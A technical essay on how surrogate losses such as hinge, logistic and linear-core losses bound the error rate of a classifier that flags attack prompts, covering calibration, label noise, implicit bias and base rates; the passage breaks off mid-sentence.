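Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative. For convex losses, this test replaces checking the condition at every η.

This follows from the slope of C(s) at zero, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). When η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so some positive score gives a lower value of C than zero does. Because C is convex, no negative score gives a lower value than zero does. The hinge, exponential, squared and logistic losses have slopes at zero of −1, −1, −2 and −1/2 (with the logistic loss in nats), so all four meet the condition that φ′(0) is negative.

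Bartlett and colleagues also give a loss that fails, although it looks harmless:

φ(m) = e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0, and e^(−m) for m > 0

A surrogate loss can be strictly convex and always decreasing but have a kink at zero, where its slope changes from −2 to −1. If a prompt has a 60% chance of being an attack (η = 0.6), raising its score from zero to a small positive value s lowers the expected loss from attacks by about 0.6s but raises the expected loss from benign inputs by about 2 × 0.4s = 0.8s. Lowering the score from zero by s raises the loss from attacks by about 1.2s and lowers the loss from benign inputs by only 0.4s. The best score is therefore exactly zero, and a classifier that flags only positive scores lets the prompt through. Its error rate on this prompt is then 20 percentage points above the Bayes error, even though its surrogate loss is as low as possible. The same thing happens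 for every η between 1/2 and 2/3.

This loss is also at least as large as the 0-1 loss everywhere, so a low average loss would still guarantee a low error rate. Minimising an upper bound on the 0-1 loss therefore does not always lead to the Bayes error. Conversely, Bartlett and colleagues show that multiplying any classification-calibrated loss by a suitable constant makes it an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

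### The ψ-transform and the proof

The next step is to measure what a wrong decision costs. At an input with η = (1 + θ)/2, where θ lies between 0 and 1, a wrong decision adds θ to the chance of a mistake. In surrogate loss it adds at least

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2)

By symmetry the cost is the same at η = (1 − θ)/2. The ψ-transform, written ψ, is the largest convex function that never exceeds ψ̃. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss the two are equal, and since the cheapest wrong score is then zero, the formula simplifies to

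ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

The theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution of inputs:

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

The proof has three steps. Let θ(x) = |2η(x) − 1|, and let W be the set of inputs where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier.

1. The excess error adds up θ(x) over the wrong decisions. With 1_W(x) equal to 1 for inputs in W and 0 elsewhere, it is E[1_W(X) θ(X)].

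2. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So ψ(excess error) ≤ E[ψ(1_W(X) θ(X))]. Since ψ(0) = 0, inputs outside W contribute nothing, and the right-hand side equals E[1_W(X) ψ(θ(X))].

3. At an input in W, the score is on the wrong side, so its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least ψ̃(θ(x)), which is at least ψ(θ(x)). At any other input, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least zero. Averaging over all inputs gives E[1_W(X) ψ(θ(X))] ≤ excess loss.

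The third step is simple to interpret for cross-entropy, where the excess loss at an input is the KL divergence between the true probability η and the reported probability q. A decision can be wrong only if q is 1/2 or on the opposite side of 1/2 from η. Among these values, q = 1/2 gives the smallest divergence.

If the loss is classification-calibrated, ψ(θ) is positive for every positive θ, so the excess error goes to zero whenever the excess loss does. Bartlett and colleagues also show that no better bound of this form exists. For any θ, they construct a distribution and a classifier whose excess error is exactly θ and whose excess loss is as close to ψ(θ) as desired. A tighter bound therefore requires assumptions about the traffic.

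### The transform for four losses

Bartlett and colleagues work out ψ for the first three losses in the table below, and ψ for the logistic loss follows from the same formula. The truncated squared loss is (1 − m)² for margins m below 1 and zero otherwise. The ordinary squared loss has the same ψ.

| Loss | Best score at η | ψ(θ) | Most excess error if the excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | +1 or −1 | θ | 1 point |
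| Truncated squared | 2η − 1 | θ² | 10 points |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points |
| Logistic (nats) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | ln 2 − h((1 + θ)/2) | 14 points |

The losses have different scales, so the last column doesn't show how hard each excess is to achieve. The important difference is near zero, where ψ is a straight line for the hinge loss and roughly a parabola for the others.

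For the logistic loss, with the entropy h measured in nats, writing out the formula gives

ψ(θ) = ½(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)

At θ = 0, both this function and its slope, ½ ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)), are zero. Its second derivative is 1/(1 − θ²), which is never below 1. A function with these properties is at least θ²/2. Substituting the excess error for θ and rearranging gives

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy in nats)

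If the loss is measured in bits, the 2 under the square root becomes 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. For this base-2 loss, Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, quotes a bound with a factor of √2 in front of the square root, which is valid but about 20% looser.

Because of the square root in the bound, guaranteeing a small excess error requires a much smaller excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 nats would look like excellent training, but it still permits 14 percentage points of excess error. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.1 points requires an excess loss of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

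### How loose the bound is in practice

The 14-point worst case is an unusual service where every input has η = 0.57 and the classifier always reports a probability just below 1/2. It is wrong 57% of the time, while the Bayes classifier is wrong 43% of the time. The two have nearly the same cross-entropy because each input is almost as likely to be benign as to be an attack.

In the invented service with 10,000 inputs, the classifier that could not tell kind B from kind C had an excess cross-entropy of 0.0073 bits, or 0.0051 nats. At that value, the bound allows up to 10 percentage points of excess error, but the classifier's actual excess error was 0.5 points.

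Most of the slack comes from the second step of the proof. Jensen's inequality allows for mildly wrong decisions spread over all the traffic, but this classifier makes badly wrong decisions on a small part of it. It disagrees with the Bayes classifier only on kind C, which is 0.5% of inputs. Applying Jensen's inequality within that part alone gives

excess error ≤ √(2w × excess cross-entropy)

where w is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. With w = 0.5%, the bound falls to 0.7 points, close to the truth. A developer who doesn't know the Bayes classifier doesn't know w, however.

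A more serious obstacle is that a developer doesn't know the excess loss either, because H(Y|X) is unknown. The bound remains valid if the whole cross-entropy L replaces the excess, but this substitution is pointless because the simple bound, error rate ≤ L/ln 2, is tighter whenever L is below 0.96 nats. Even a classifier that always reports a probability of 1/2 achieves 0.69 nats.

Sampling error is also an obstacle at the smallest values. With losses capped at 10 bits, as before, Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly 300 trillion held-out examples to estimate L to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

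The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to train with cross-entropy than as a certificate for a particular classifier.

### Traffic with few close calls

The square root comes from inputs with η near 1/2, where a wrong decision adds little to the loss. If the traffic has no such inputs, the bound becomes linear. Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec studied the simplest condition of this kind, which requires η to be at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at every input.

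Suppose η is always at least 0.4 away from 1/2, so it is either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Every wrong decision then has θ of at least 0.8 and adds at least ψ(0.8) = 0.368 nats to the excess cross-entropy. Since a wrong decision adds at most 1 to the chance of a mistake, the excess error is at most 1/0.368, or about 2.7, times the excess cross-entropy. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) derives this factor.

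A slightly more careful argument gives a smaller factor. A wrong decision adds only θ, and ψ(θ)/θ grows with θ, so the factor can be 0.8/0.368, or about 2.2. Zhong gives this value.

When the Bayes error is zero, η is always 0 or 1 and the factor falls to 1/ln 2, about 1.44. The lowest possible cross-entropy is then zero, so the excess loss is the whole loss, and the bound becomes the familiar rule that each mistake adds at least one bit of loss.

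The following table gives the largest excess error, in percentage points, under each assumption. The middle column uses Frank's factor.

| Excess cross-entropy (nats) | Any traffic | η at least 0.4 from 1/2 | Bayes error zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 27 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

Under the 0.4 condition, an excess loss of about 0.0004 nats guarantees at most 0.1 percentage points of excess error. This is over 700 times the excess loss that the general bound allows for the same guarantee.

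The 10,000-input service meets a weaker version of the condition. Kind B has the η closest to 1/2, at 0.267, a distance of 0.233. The more careful factor is then 4.1, and the bound for the classifier that could not tell B from C is 2.1 points, compared with 10 from the general formula.

Real traffic probably doesn't satisfy a strict gap. A single kind of role-play prompt with η = 0.45 would violate it, and we can't tell from one label per prompt whether such a kind exists. A small violation adds little excess error, though. If 1% of inputs have η within 0.4 of 1/2, wrong decisions on them add at most 0.8 percentage points, and the linear bound still applies to the other inputs.

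Bartlett and colleagues use a gentler condition, which Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced. It allows close calls but limits how many there are. The probability that η lies within ε of 1/2, without being exactly 1/2, must be at most a constant times ε^β. A larger β means fewer close calls. For the logistic loss, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues then bounds the excess error by a constant times

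(excess cross-entropy)^((1 + β)/(2 + β))

The exponent is 1/2 when β = 0, a value that puts no real restriction on the traffic, and it approaches 1 as β grows. When β = 1, the exponent is 2/3, so reducing the excess loss by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of 100, compared with about 32 under the square root. The developer gets the tighter bound without having to know β or change the training.

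### Why smooth losses have a square-root rate

The logistic, exponential and squared losses all curve at a margin of zero, and this curvature produces the square root. At an input with η = (1 + θ)/2, the expected loss for a small score s is approximately

φ(0) + θ φ′(0) s + ½ φ″(0) s²

The middle term rewards a score on the correct side, but only in proportion to θ. The last term penalises any score away from zero. The best compromise is s = −θ φ′(0)/φ″(0), which is also proportional to θ. The saving compared with a score of zero is a product of two small quantities:

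ψ(θ) ≈ θ² φ′(0)² / (2 φ″(0))

For the logistic loss, φ′(0) = −1/2 and φ″(0) = 1/4, which gives θ²/2 again.

The hinge loss is linear until the margin reaches 1, so it has no curvature at zero. If η is even slightly above 1/2, the best score is 1, which lowers the expected loss by θ compared with a score of zero. For an input with η = 0.55, that reduction is 0.1. The best logistic score for the same input is 0.2, which lowers the expected loss by only 0.005 nats.

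Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, prove that this pattern holds for any convex loss that has a continuous second derivative that is positive at zero and a slope there with the right sign. For these losses, ψ(θ) lies between two positive multiples of θ² when θ is small, so the rate is exactly a square root. Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner had earlier shown, under stronger conditions, that the rate could be no better than a square root. They also showed that piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge have a linear rate. Mao and colleagues extend the square-root result to the version of cross-entropy used with three or more classes, so it also applies to a classifier that sorts attacks into several types.

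The hinge loss has a linear rate, but it is harder to minimise than the logistic loss. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) compares the standard guarantees for convex problems, such as training a linear probe. After N steps of gradient descent, the excess of a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, is at most proportional to 1/N. For a loss with corners, such as the hinge loss, it is at most proportional to 1/√N. Converting the logistic loss to an error rate involves taking a square root, which turns 1/N into 1/√N, so both losses end up with the same guaranteed rate for the error.

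Many researchers thought this tradeoff was unavoidable. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mehrdad Mahdavi and colleagues on losses between the hinge and the logistic, which found that smoother losses worsened the conversion. One way to avoid the tradeoff was to give up convexity. The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(km) with k a positive constant, is smooth and has ψ(θ) = θ, but its graph flattens for very wrong scores, so gradient descent gets little signal from the worst mistakes.

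### Smooth losses with a straight middle

The theorem of Mao and colleagues leaves a gap, because it requires positive curvature at zero. A convex loss can be smooth everywhere and still be straight around zero. Mohri and Zhong build such losses, which they call linear-core surrogates, by joining a straight segment to two smooth tails. The version based on the logistic loss is

- φ(m) = 1 − m + 2 ln 2, for −1 ≤ m ≤ 1
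- φ(m) = 2 ln(1 + e^(1 − m)), for m > 1
- φ(m) = 2 + 2 ln(1 + e^(−1 − m)), for m < −1

The slopes match at both joins, where each is −1, so the loss has no corners. The linear bound takes two lines to prove. For η = (1 + θ)/2, a score of 1 has expected loss φ(0) − θ. By convexity, a score on the wrong side has expected loss of at least φ(0). A wrong decision therefore costs at least θ, and

excess error ≤ excess loss

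The exact minimum gives ψ(θ) = θ + 2ψ_log(θ), where ψ_log is the transform of the ordinary logistic loss in nats. An excess loss of 0.01 then limits excess error to just under 1 percentage point, compared with 14 for the ordinary logistic loss, although the two losses are on different scales.

Cao and colleagues had already derived the same kind of loss in a different way. They start from the lowest attainable loss as a function of η, which for the logistic loss is the binary entropy, a smooth, concave function. To this they add min(η, 1 − η), the lowest attainable chance of a mistake, which has a corner at 1/2. The corner makes ψ linear, and the loss that corresponds to the sum is still convex and smooth. Their method works for any prediction problem with finitely many labels and possible predictions. With two classes, it produces exactly half the loss above. Mohri and Zhong point out that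 with more classes, each training step in Cao and colleagues' method requires solving an extra optimisation problem, which Mohri and Zhong's explicit formulas avoid.

Unlike the hinge loss, this loss lets an operator recover η from the best score. When η is above 1/2, that score is 1 + ln(η/(1 − η)), so subtracting 1 gives the log-odds, which determine η. This is useful for flagging inputs at a probability threshold other than 1/2.

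A narrower straight segment gives a weaker guarantee. If the segment runs from −τ to τ, the bound is excess error ≤ excess loss/τ. Mohri and Zhong computed both excesses for inputs with η between 0.5001 and 0.6. With τ between 0.1 and 5, the excess error was proportional to the excess loss. With τ = 0.00001, it was proportional to the square root of the excess loss, as with the logistic loss. This happens because the exact transform is τθ + 2ψ_log(θ), whose second term is about θ² and so is larger than τθ unless θ is smaller than τ.

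Mohri and Zhong contrast their losses with Huber smoothing, which replaces part of the hinge loss with a parabola and generally brings back the square root in the bound. The effect depends on where the parabola is. A hinge loss rounded only between margins of 0.5 and 1.5 would still be straight around zero and would keep a linear bound. In their introduction, they confusingly attribute the square root to "vanishing curvature", but their later discussion makes clear that the cause is curvature that does not vanish at zero.

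A one-sided version of the loss, which is linear for all margins below 1, also did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 photographs with deliberately corrupted labels. Ambiguous images were more likely to receive a wrong label, much as annotators might mislabel borderline prompts. With 30% of the labels corrupted, a network trained with the new loss reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for cross-entropy. The gap was about 1 point at 20% corruption and 2.4 points at 60%.

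Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain to the constant slope. Under the one-sided loss, a mislabeled example has the same influence on training however strongly the classifier's score disagrees with the label, whereas under cross-entropy its influence grows with the disagreement. This mechanism is different from the linear bound, so the experiment is evidence of robustness to wrong labels and doesn't test the faster rate. The results are also single accuracies with no spread over repeated runs, so the 1-point gap is hard to interpret.

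## When the guarantee fails in ordinary training

The inequality ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss holds for every classifier, but it guarantees that the error rate approaches the Bayes error only if training drives the excess loss to zero. This would happen if the classifier family included every measurable function (in practice, any rule that turns an input into a score), the developer knew the expected loss exactly rather than estimating it from a sample, the training labels were correct, and the optimiser found the minimum. Real projects violate all four assumptions to some degree, and some violations do much more damage than others.

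### A family that is too small

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the family contains only scores of the form w·x, where w is an adjustable weight. Ninety percent of inputs have x = 1 and label +1, and the other 10% have x = 100 and label −1. A rule that flags only x = 1 is always right, so the Bayes error is zero. No score in the family gives that rule, because w·1 and w·100 always have the same sign. Any positive w misclassifies 10% of inputs, and any negative w misclassifies 90%.

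The expected logistic loss, in nats, is

0.9 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(100w))

| w | Expected loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.030 | 0.642 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.751 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 10% |
| 1 | 10.28 | 10% |

The loss is lowest at w ≈ −0.030, so perfect optimisation with unlimited, correctly labelled data selects a classifier that makes nine times as many errors as necessary. At x = 1 this classifier gives an attack probability of 49%, just on the wrong side of the threshold, so each mistake adds little to the loss. A positive w makes fewer mistakes, but they occur at x = 100, where the score is 100 times as large, so each prediction is wrong with high confidence and adds much more to the loss.

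Swapping the labels makes the example resemble a service where 10% of inputs are attacks. The trained classifier then flags every input, although flagging none would be right 90% of the time.

All of this is consistent with the theorem. The lowest loss over all functions is zero here, so the excess loss is the full 0.642 nats. Each mistake has a loss of at least one bit (0.693 nats), so the error rate can be as high as 93%.

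### Comparing a classifier with the best in its family

One response is to compare a classifier with the best member of its own family, usually written H, instead of with the Bayes classifier. A surrogate loss is H-consistent if driving the expected loss towards its lowest value in H also drives the error rate towards its lowest value in H. The logistic loss is not H-consistent for the one-weight family above. Zhong cites experiments from 2013 in which some H-consistent losses that did not lead to the Bayes error over all functions significantly outperformed a loss that did.

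H-consistency describes only a limit. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, give the current form of a stronger guarantee, the H-consistency bound:

(error rate − lowest error rate in H) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ((loss − lowest loss in H) + M_φ)

Here Γ is an increasing, concave function with Γ(0) = 0. For the logistic loss and the one-weight family, it is the inverse of ψ. M₀₁ and M_φ are the minimizability gaps of the 0-1 loss and the surrogate loss. Each gap is the lowest expected loss that a single member of H achieves, minus the average loss when the best member of H is chosen separately for each input.

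In the two-point example, if w could be chosen separately for each point, a large positive w at x = 1 and a large negative w at x = 100 would bring both losses as close to zero as desired. The gaps are therefore 0.1 for the 0-1 loss and 0.642 nats for the logistic loss. For the trained classifier, the left side of the bound is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the right side is Γ(0.642), or about 0.98. The bound holds but is almost uninformative. Without the gaps, the left side would be 0.8 and the right side zero, so the bound would be false.

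H-consistency bounds are more useful when the restriction on the family is harmless. Suppose every label is certain and a developer allows any function whose scores lie between −2 and 2. The lowest possible logistic loss is then 0.127 nats. Unrestricted functions can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so all of this counts as excess, and the one-bit rule would allow an error rate of up to 18%. But the best function in the family also has the lowest loss the family allows at each input, so the gap is zero. The H-consistency bound then shows that a classifier that reaches the lowest loss in the family makes no mistakes.

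The approximation error is the difference between the lowest loss achievable within the family and the lowest achievable by any function. The minimizability gap is never larger than this error, and *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) shows that it can be strictly smaller when each input's label is certain. For most families, however, nobody can calculate the gap. Zhong writes that it depends on the family and the distribution, and that we "cannot hope to estimate or minimize" it. A developer can therefore use an H-consistency bound to see that restricting the family might add to the loss, but not to find out how much it does.

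### How badly a convex loss can do

Every convex, classification-calibrated surrogate loss φ fails on the two-point example. At w = 0, the slope of the expected loss is φ′(0) times the average of y·x, and that average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Since φ′(0) is negative for all these losses, the expected loss rises as w increases from zero. By convexity, the minimum must be at a negative w.

Adding a constant to the score would help, because 50 − x classifies both points correctly, but Ben-David and his co-authors prove that a constant is not enough in general. For any convex loss and any ν above zero, there are data on which some linear rule has an error rate of at most ν, while the rule that minimises the loss has an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

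The construction uses four groups of inputs. With ν = 1%, 99% of inputs lie close to zero, half of them at x = d with label +1 and half at x = −d with label −1. The remaining 1% are split equally between x = −1 with label +1 and x = 1 with label −1. A classifier that flags positive x misclassifies 1% of inputs. But the average of y·x, where y is the label, is 0.99d − 0.01, which is negative if d is below about 0.0101. The trained classifier then flags negative x and misclassifies 99% of inputs.

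In both examples a few inputs lie about a hundred times as far from zero as the others. Ben-David and his co-authors also show what limits the damage. Scale the inputs so that none is longer than 1, and suppose that some linear classifier has scores between −K and K and gives a margin of at least 1 to all but a share ν of inputs. Its hinge loss is zero on most inputs and at most K + 1 on the rest, so its average is at most (K + 1)ν. The classifier that minimises the hinge loss has an average no higher than that, and an error rate never exceeds the average hinge loss. So

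error rate ≤ (K + 1)ν

With K = 10 and ν = 0.1%, the limit is 1.1%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than half that. For large K, the lower bound on the worst-case error rate grows in proportion to K for the logistic loss, in proportion to K² for the squared loss, and exponentially in K for the exponential loss. With the same K and ν, the exponential loss can produce an error rate of at least 12.5%.

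In the two-point example, scaling puts the inputs at 0.01 and 1. A margin of 1 at the 0.01 input requires w = 100, so K is 100, ν is 10%, and the bound exceeds 100%.

### Randomly flipped labels

Random label errors alone do little harm if the family is unrestricted. Suppose each label is flipped with probability r, below 1/2, regardless of the input. The probability that a label is +1 changes from η to r + (1 − 2r)η, which is on the same side of 1/2 as η. The Bayes classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the Bayes classifier for the true ones.

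Labeling mistakes do more harm when they fall mostly on one class than when they are spread evenly. If annotators miss 30% of attacks but never mislabel a benign input, an input with probability η of being an attack is labeled as one with probability 0.7η. This exceeds 1/2 only when η is above about 0.71, so even an ideally trained classifier lets through an input that has a 60% chance of being an attack.

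Randomly flipped labels can seriously harm training when the family of classifiers is small. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) studied boosting algorithms, which build a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Their theorem covers every convex, non-increasing loss that approaches zero for large margins and has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, including the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, they construct a dataset that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Minimising the expected loss on that dataset with noisy labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time.

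The dataset has two features and four examples, all with a true label of +1. The examples are (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.01 and 10% of labels flipped, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about 2.3 and 18.8.

| Input | Copies | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score after training on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
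| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | 0.01 | −0.16 |

When 10% of labels are flipped, the ideal score for every input is ln 9, or about 2.2. The example (1, 0) keeps the first weight near that value, because a larger weight would add more loss on its flipped copies than it removed on the correctly labeled ones. A first weight of 2.3 adds only 0.023 to each of the other scores. Increasing the second weight raises the score of (0.01, 0.05) five times as fast as it lowers the score of (0.01, −0.01), so the total loss falls even though two of the four examples end up misclassified. Without noise, the first weight could grow indefinitely and all four scores would be positive.

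Long and Servedio also show that a boosting algorithm cannot avoid this failure by stopping after a fixed number of rounds or by limiting the total size of the weights. But they choose the margin γ after fixing the loss and the flip rate. They leave open whether these algorithms can tolerate a flip rate that is small compared with the margin, and the theorem doesn't show how often real data resemble their example.

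### Replies to Long and Servedio

Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues responded in 2015 with the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, where m is the margin. It is the hinge loss without the flat part, so it can be negative. If the length of the weight vector is limited, the minimiser points in the same direction as the average of y·x, the label times the input. Random label flips shorten that average but don't change its direction, so they don't change any decision.

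However, those decisions may be bad to begin with. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) give three points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which minimizing the unhinged loss gives a 50% error rate even without noise. Extra margin on a correctly classified example lowers the loss as much as fixing a mistake does. Minimizing it would also give a negative w in the two-point example. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

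Other researchers used non-convex losses. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) shows, in a test based on Long and Servedio's problem, that mislabelled examples far from the boundary have a large influence under the logistic loss. A non-convex loss can reduce this influence by flattening out for badly misclassified examples. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) provides experimental evidence that BrownBoost, which uses this approach, withstands random label flips. However, an optimiser may get stuck at a point where a non-convex loss is above its minimum.

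Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes from using linear classifiers. They first extend the negative result to proper losses that treat the two labels differently. They then design a boosting algorithm that works with several families of classifiers and any of a broad class of convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm can still fail with linear classifiers, but with decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers it learns the Bayes classifier at any flip rate below 1/2.

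This diagnosis seems right, and Long and Servedio agree with much of it in their original paper. They explain that their result is compatible with earlier proofs that boosting reaches the Bayes error, because those proofs assume that a linear combination can achieve as low a loss as any function. They also point to boosting algorithms that tolerate any flip rate below 1/2 and build branching programs, which resemble decision trees. But Mansour and colleagues assume that the training set covers every possible input, so their result doesn't address how well a richer family generalises. Linear probes remain common, and the original warning still applies to them.

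### Three sources of excess loss

With a finite sample, the excess loss of a trained classifier has three parts:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

- Approximation error is the lowest expected loss in the family minus the lowest over all functions.
- Estimation error is the further loss from minimising the average over a training sample instead of the expected loss.
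- Optimisation error is the change in expected loss because the algorithm returns something other than the exact minimiser of the training loss.

In the two-point example, all 0.642 nats are approximation error, so more data would not help, because it reduces only estimation error. A larger family reduces approximation error but usually increases estimation error, because more of its members fit the sample by chance.

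Optimisation error can be negative. If the exact minimiser overfits the training sample, an algorithm that stops before reaching it may return a better classifier.

This accounting also assumes that the training loss has an exact minimiser, which it often lacks for flexible classifiers. Suppose a linear score with weights w classifies every training example correctly, with a smallest margin of m. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies every margin by c, so the average logistic loss is at most ln(1 + e^(−cm)). The loss therefore approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it.

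Even a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can separate 3,000 prompts under any assignment of labels, as long as no prompt's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. When coin tosses decide the labels, the training loss can therefore fall below ln 2, but the expected loss cannot, so the ψ bound remains true.

### What training selects when many classifiers fit

Many directions of w separate such a training set, and all of them can bring the training loss close to zero. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that some generalise well and others don't. The loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. The optimiser's tendency to reach certain directions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

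Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified this preference for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the one whose smallest margin is largest relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the updates and determine the final direction.

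After t steps, the training loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance between the direction of the weights and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The classifier's decisions can therefore keep improving long after the training loss looks negligible.

The held-out loss may rise during training. If a held-out attack has a score of −1, its loss is 1.3 nats. If the weights then grow tenfold without changing direction, the decision stays the same but the loss rises to 10 nats. A rising held-out loss weakens the bound L/ln 2 on the error rate, even when the error rate is steady or falling.

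The separator that training selects also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each weight, adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises known results showing that Adam approaches the same Euclidean maximum-margin direction as gradient descent when this constant is fixed, but maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight when the constant is omitted.

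Two linear classifiers can disagree on a new input even though both their training losses approach zero. With one training attack at (1, 0.1) and one benign input at (−1, −0.1), the Euclidean maximum-margin direction is (1, 0.1), while the other criterion gives (1, 1). A new input at (−0.2, 1) scores −0.1 under the first and 0.8 under the second, so the first classifier lets it through and the second flags it.

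Batch size can also change which separator Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, without a stability constant, converges to the Euclidean separator if it processes one example at a time and to a different one if it processes the whole dataset at each step.

The theory is weaker for neural networks. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) summarises results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training generally approaches a point where no small change improves the margin to first order, but the margin there may not be the largest possible.

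### When a large margin is not enough

A maximum-margin separator fits every training label, including those that are wrong or were the less likely outcome. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse the harm this causes. They assume normally distributed features and labels whose log-odds are a linear function of those features, so a logistic model can represent the true probabilities with no approximation error. The labels are noisy, but the classifier can still separate the training examples because it has at least as many features as examples.

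If gradient descent runs forever, the training loss goes to zero while the expected loss goes to infinity. The reported probabilities approach 0 or 1 and remain wrong by a fixed amount on average. If training stops at a well-chosen time, both the excess loss and the excess error go to zero as the sample grows.

The error rate can also get worse. For a class of these problems in which the number of features grows slightly faster than the number of examples n, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy. In their simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the excess loss and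 excess error were both small at a suitable stopping time, and both grew as training continued to the point of fitting every label.

Other researchers have found settings where a maximum-margin classifier does well despite noisy labels, and Wu and colleagues don't dispute those results. Their stopping rule uses the true weights, which no developer knows, but a developer can instead track the held-out loss and error rate during training. If only the loss rises, the weights may simply be growing, as Soudry and colleagues describe. If the error rate rises as well, the classifier is probably fitting noise.

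Penalizing the squared length of the weights has a similar effect to early stopping. Wu and colleagues show that for each stopping time, a matching penalty strength gives weights that differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor of at most about 3.4. Within these bounds, tuning the penalty and tuning the stopping time can still produce classifiers that disagree on some inputs.

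## Rare attacks and unequal costs

The guarantees so far all concern the error rate, which is a poor measure of a classifier when attacks are rare. A classifier that flags nothing is wrong only on attacks, so its error rate equals the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and the Bayes error can't be higher than that. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, this classifier is 99.999% accurate.

Cross-entropy can be just as misleading. On the same traffic, a classifier that reports an attack probability of 1 in 100,000 for every input detects nothing, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.00013 nats. The general bound on excess error doesn't help either. A classifier that flags nothing has an excess error of at most 0.001 percentage points, but the bound guarantees an excess error that small only if the excess loss is below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

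### How many flagged inputs are attacks

Suppose a service with this prevalence receives 10 million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 benign inputs, so fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs are attacks. Its error rate is about 100 times that of a classifier that flags nothing.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

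odds that a flagged input is an attack = π/(1 − π) × (share of attacks caught)/(false positive rate)

The second fraction here is 950, which would be impressive on most benchmarks, but the first is 1/99,999. For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. At the 17% prevalence of the *JailbreaksOverTime* dataset, about 99.5% of the inputs the original classifier flagged would be attacks.

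A classifier may still be useful even if 99% of its flags are false alarms. Ten thousand false alarms in 10 million inputs may be acceptable if a flag only sends the input to a second, more careful check, but may be too many if a flag blocks the user.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a benign input and c_FN the cost of missing an attack, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. At an input whose true probability of being an attack is η, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − η)c_FP and letting it through has an expected cost of ηc_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

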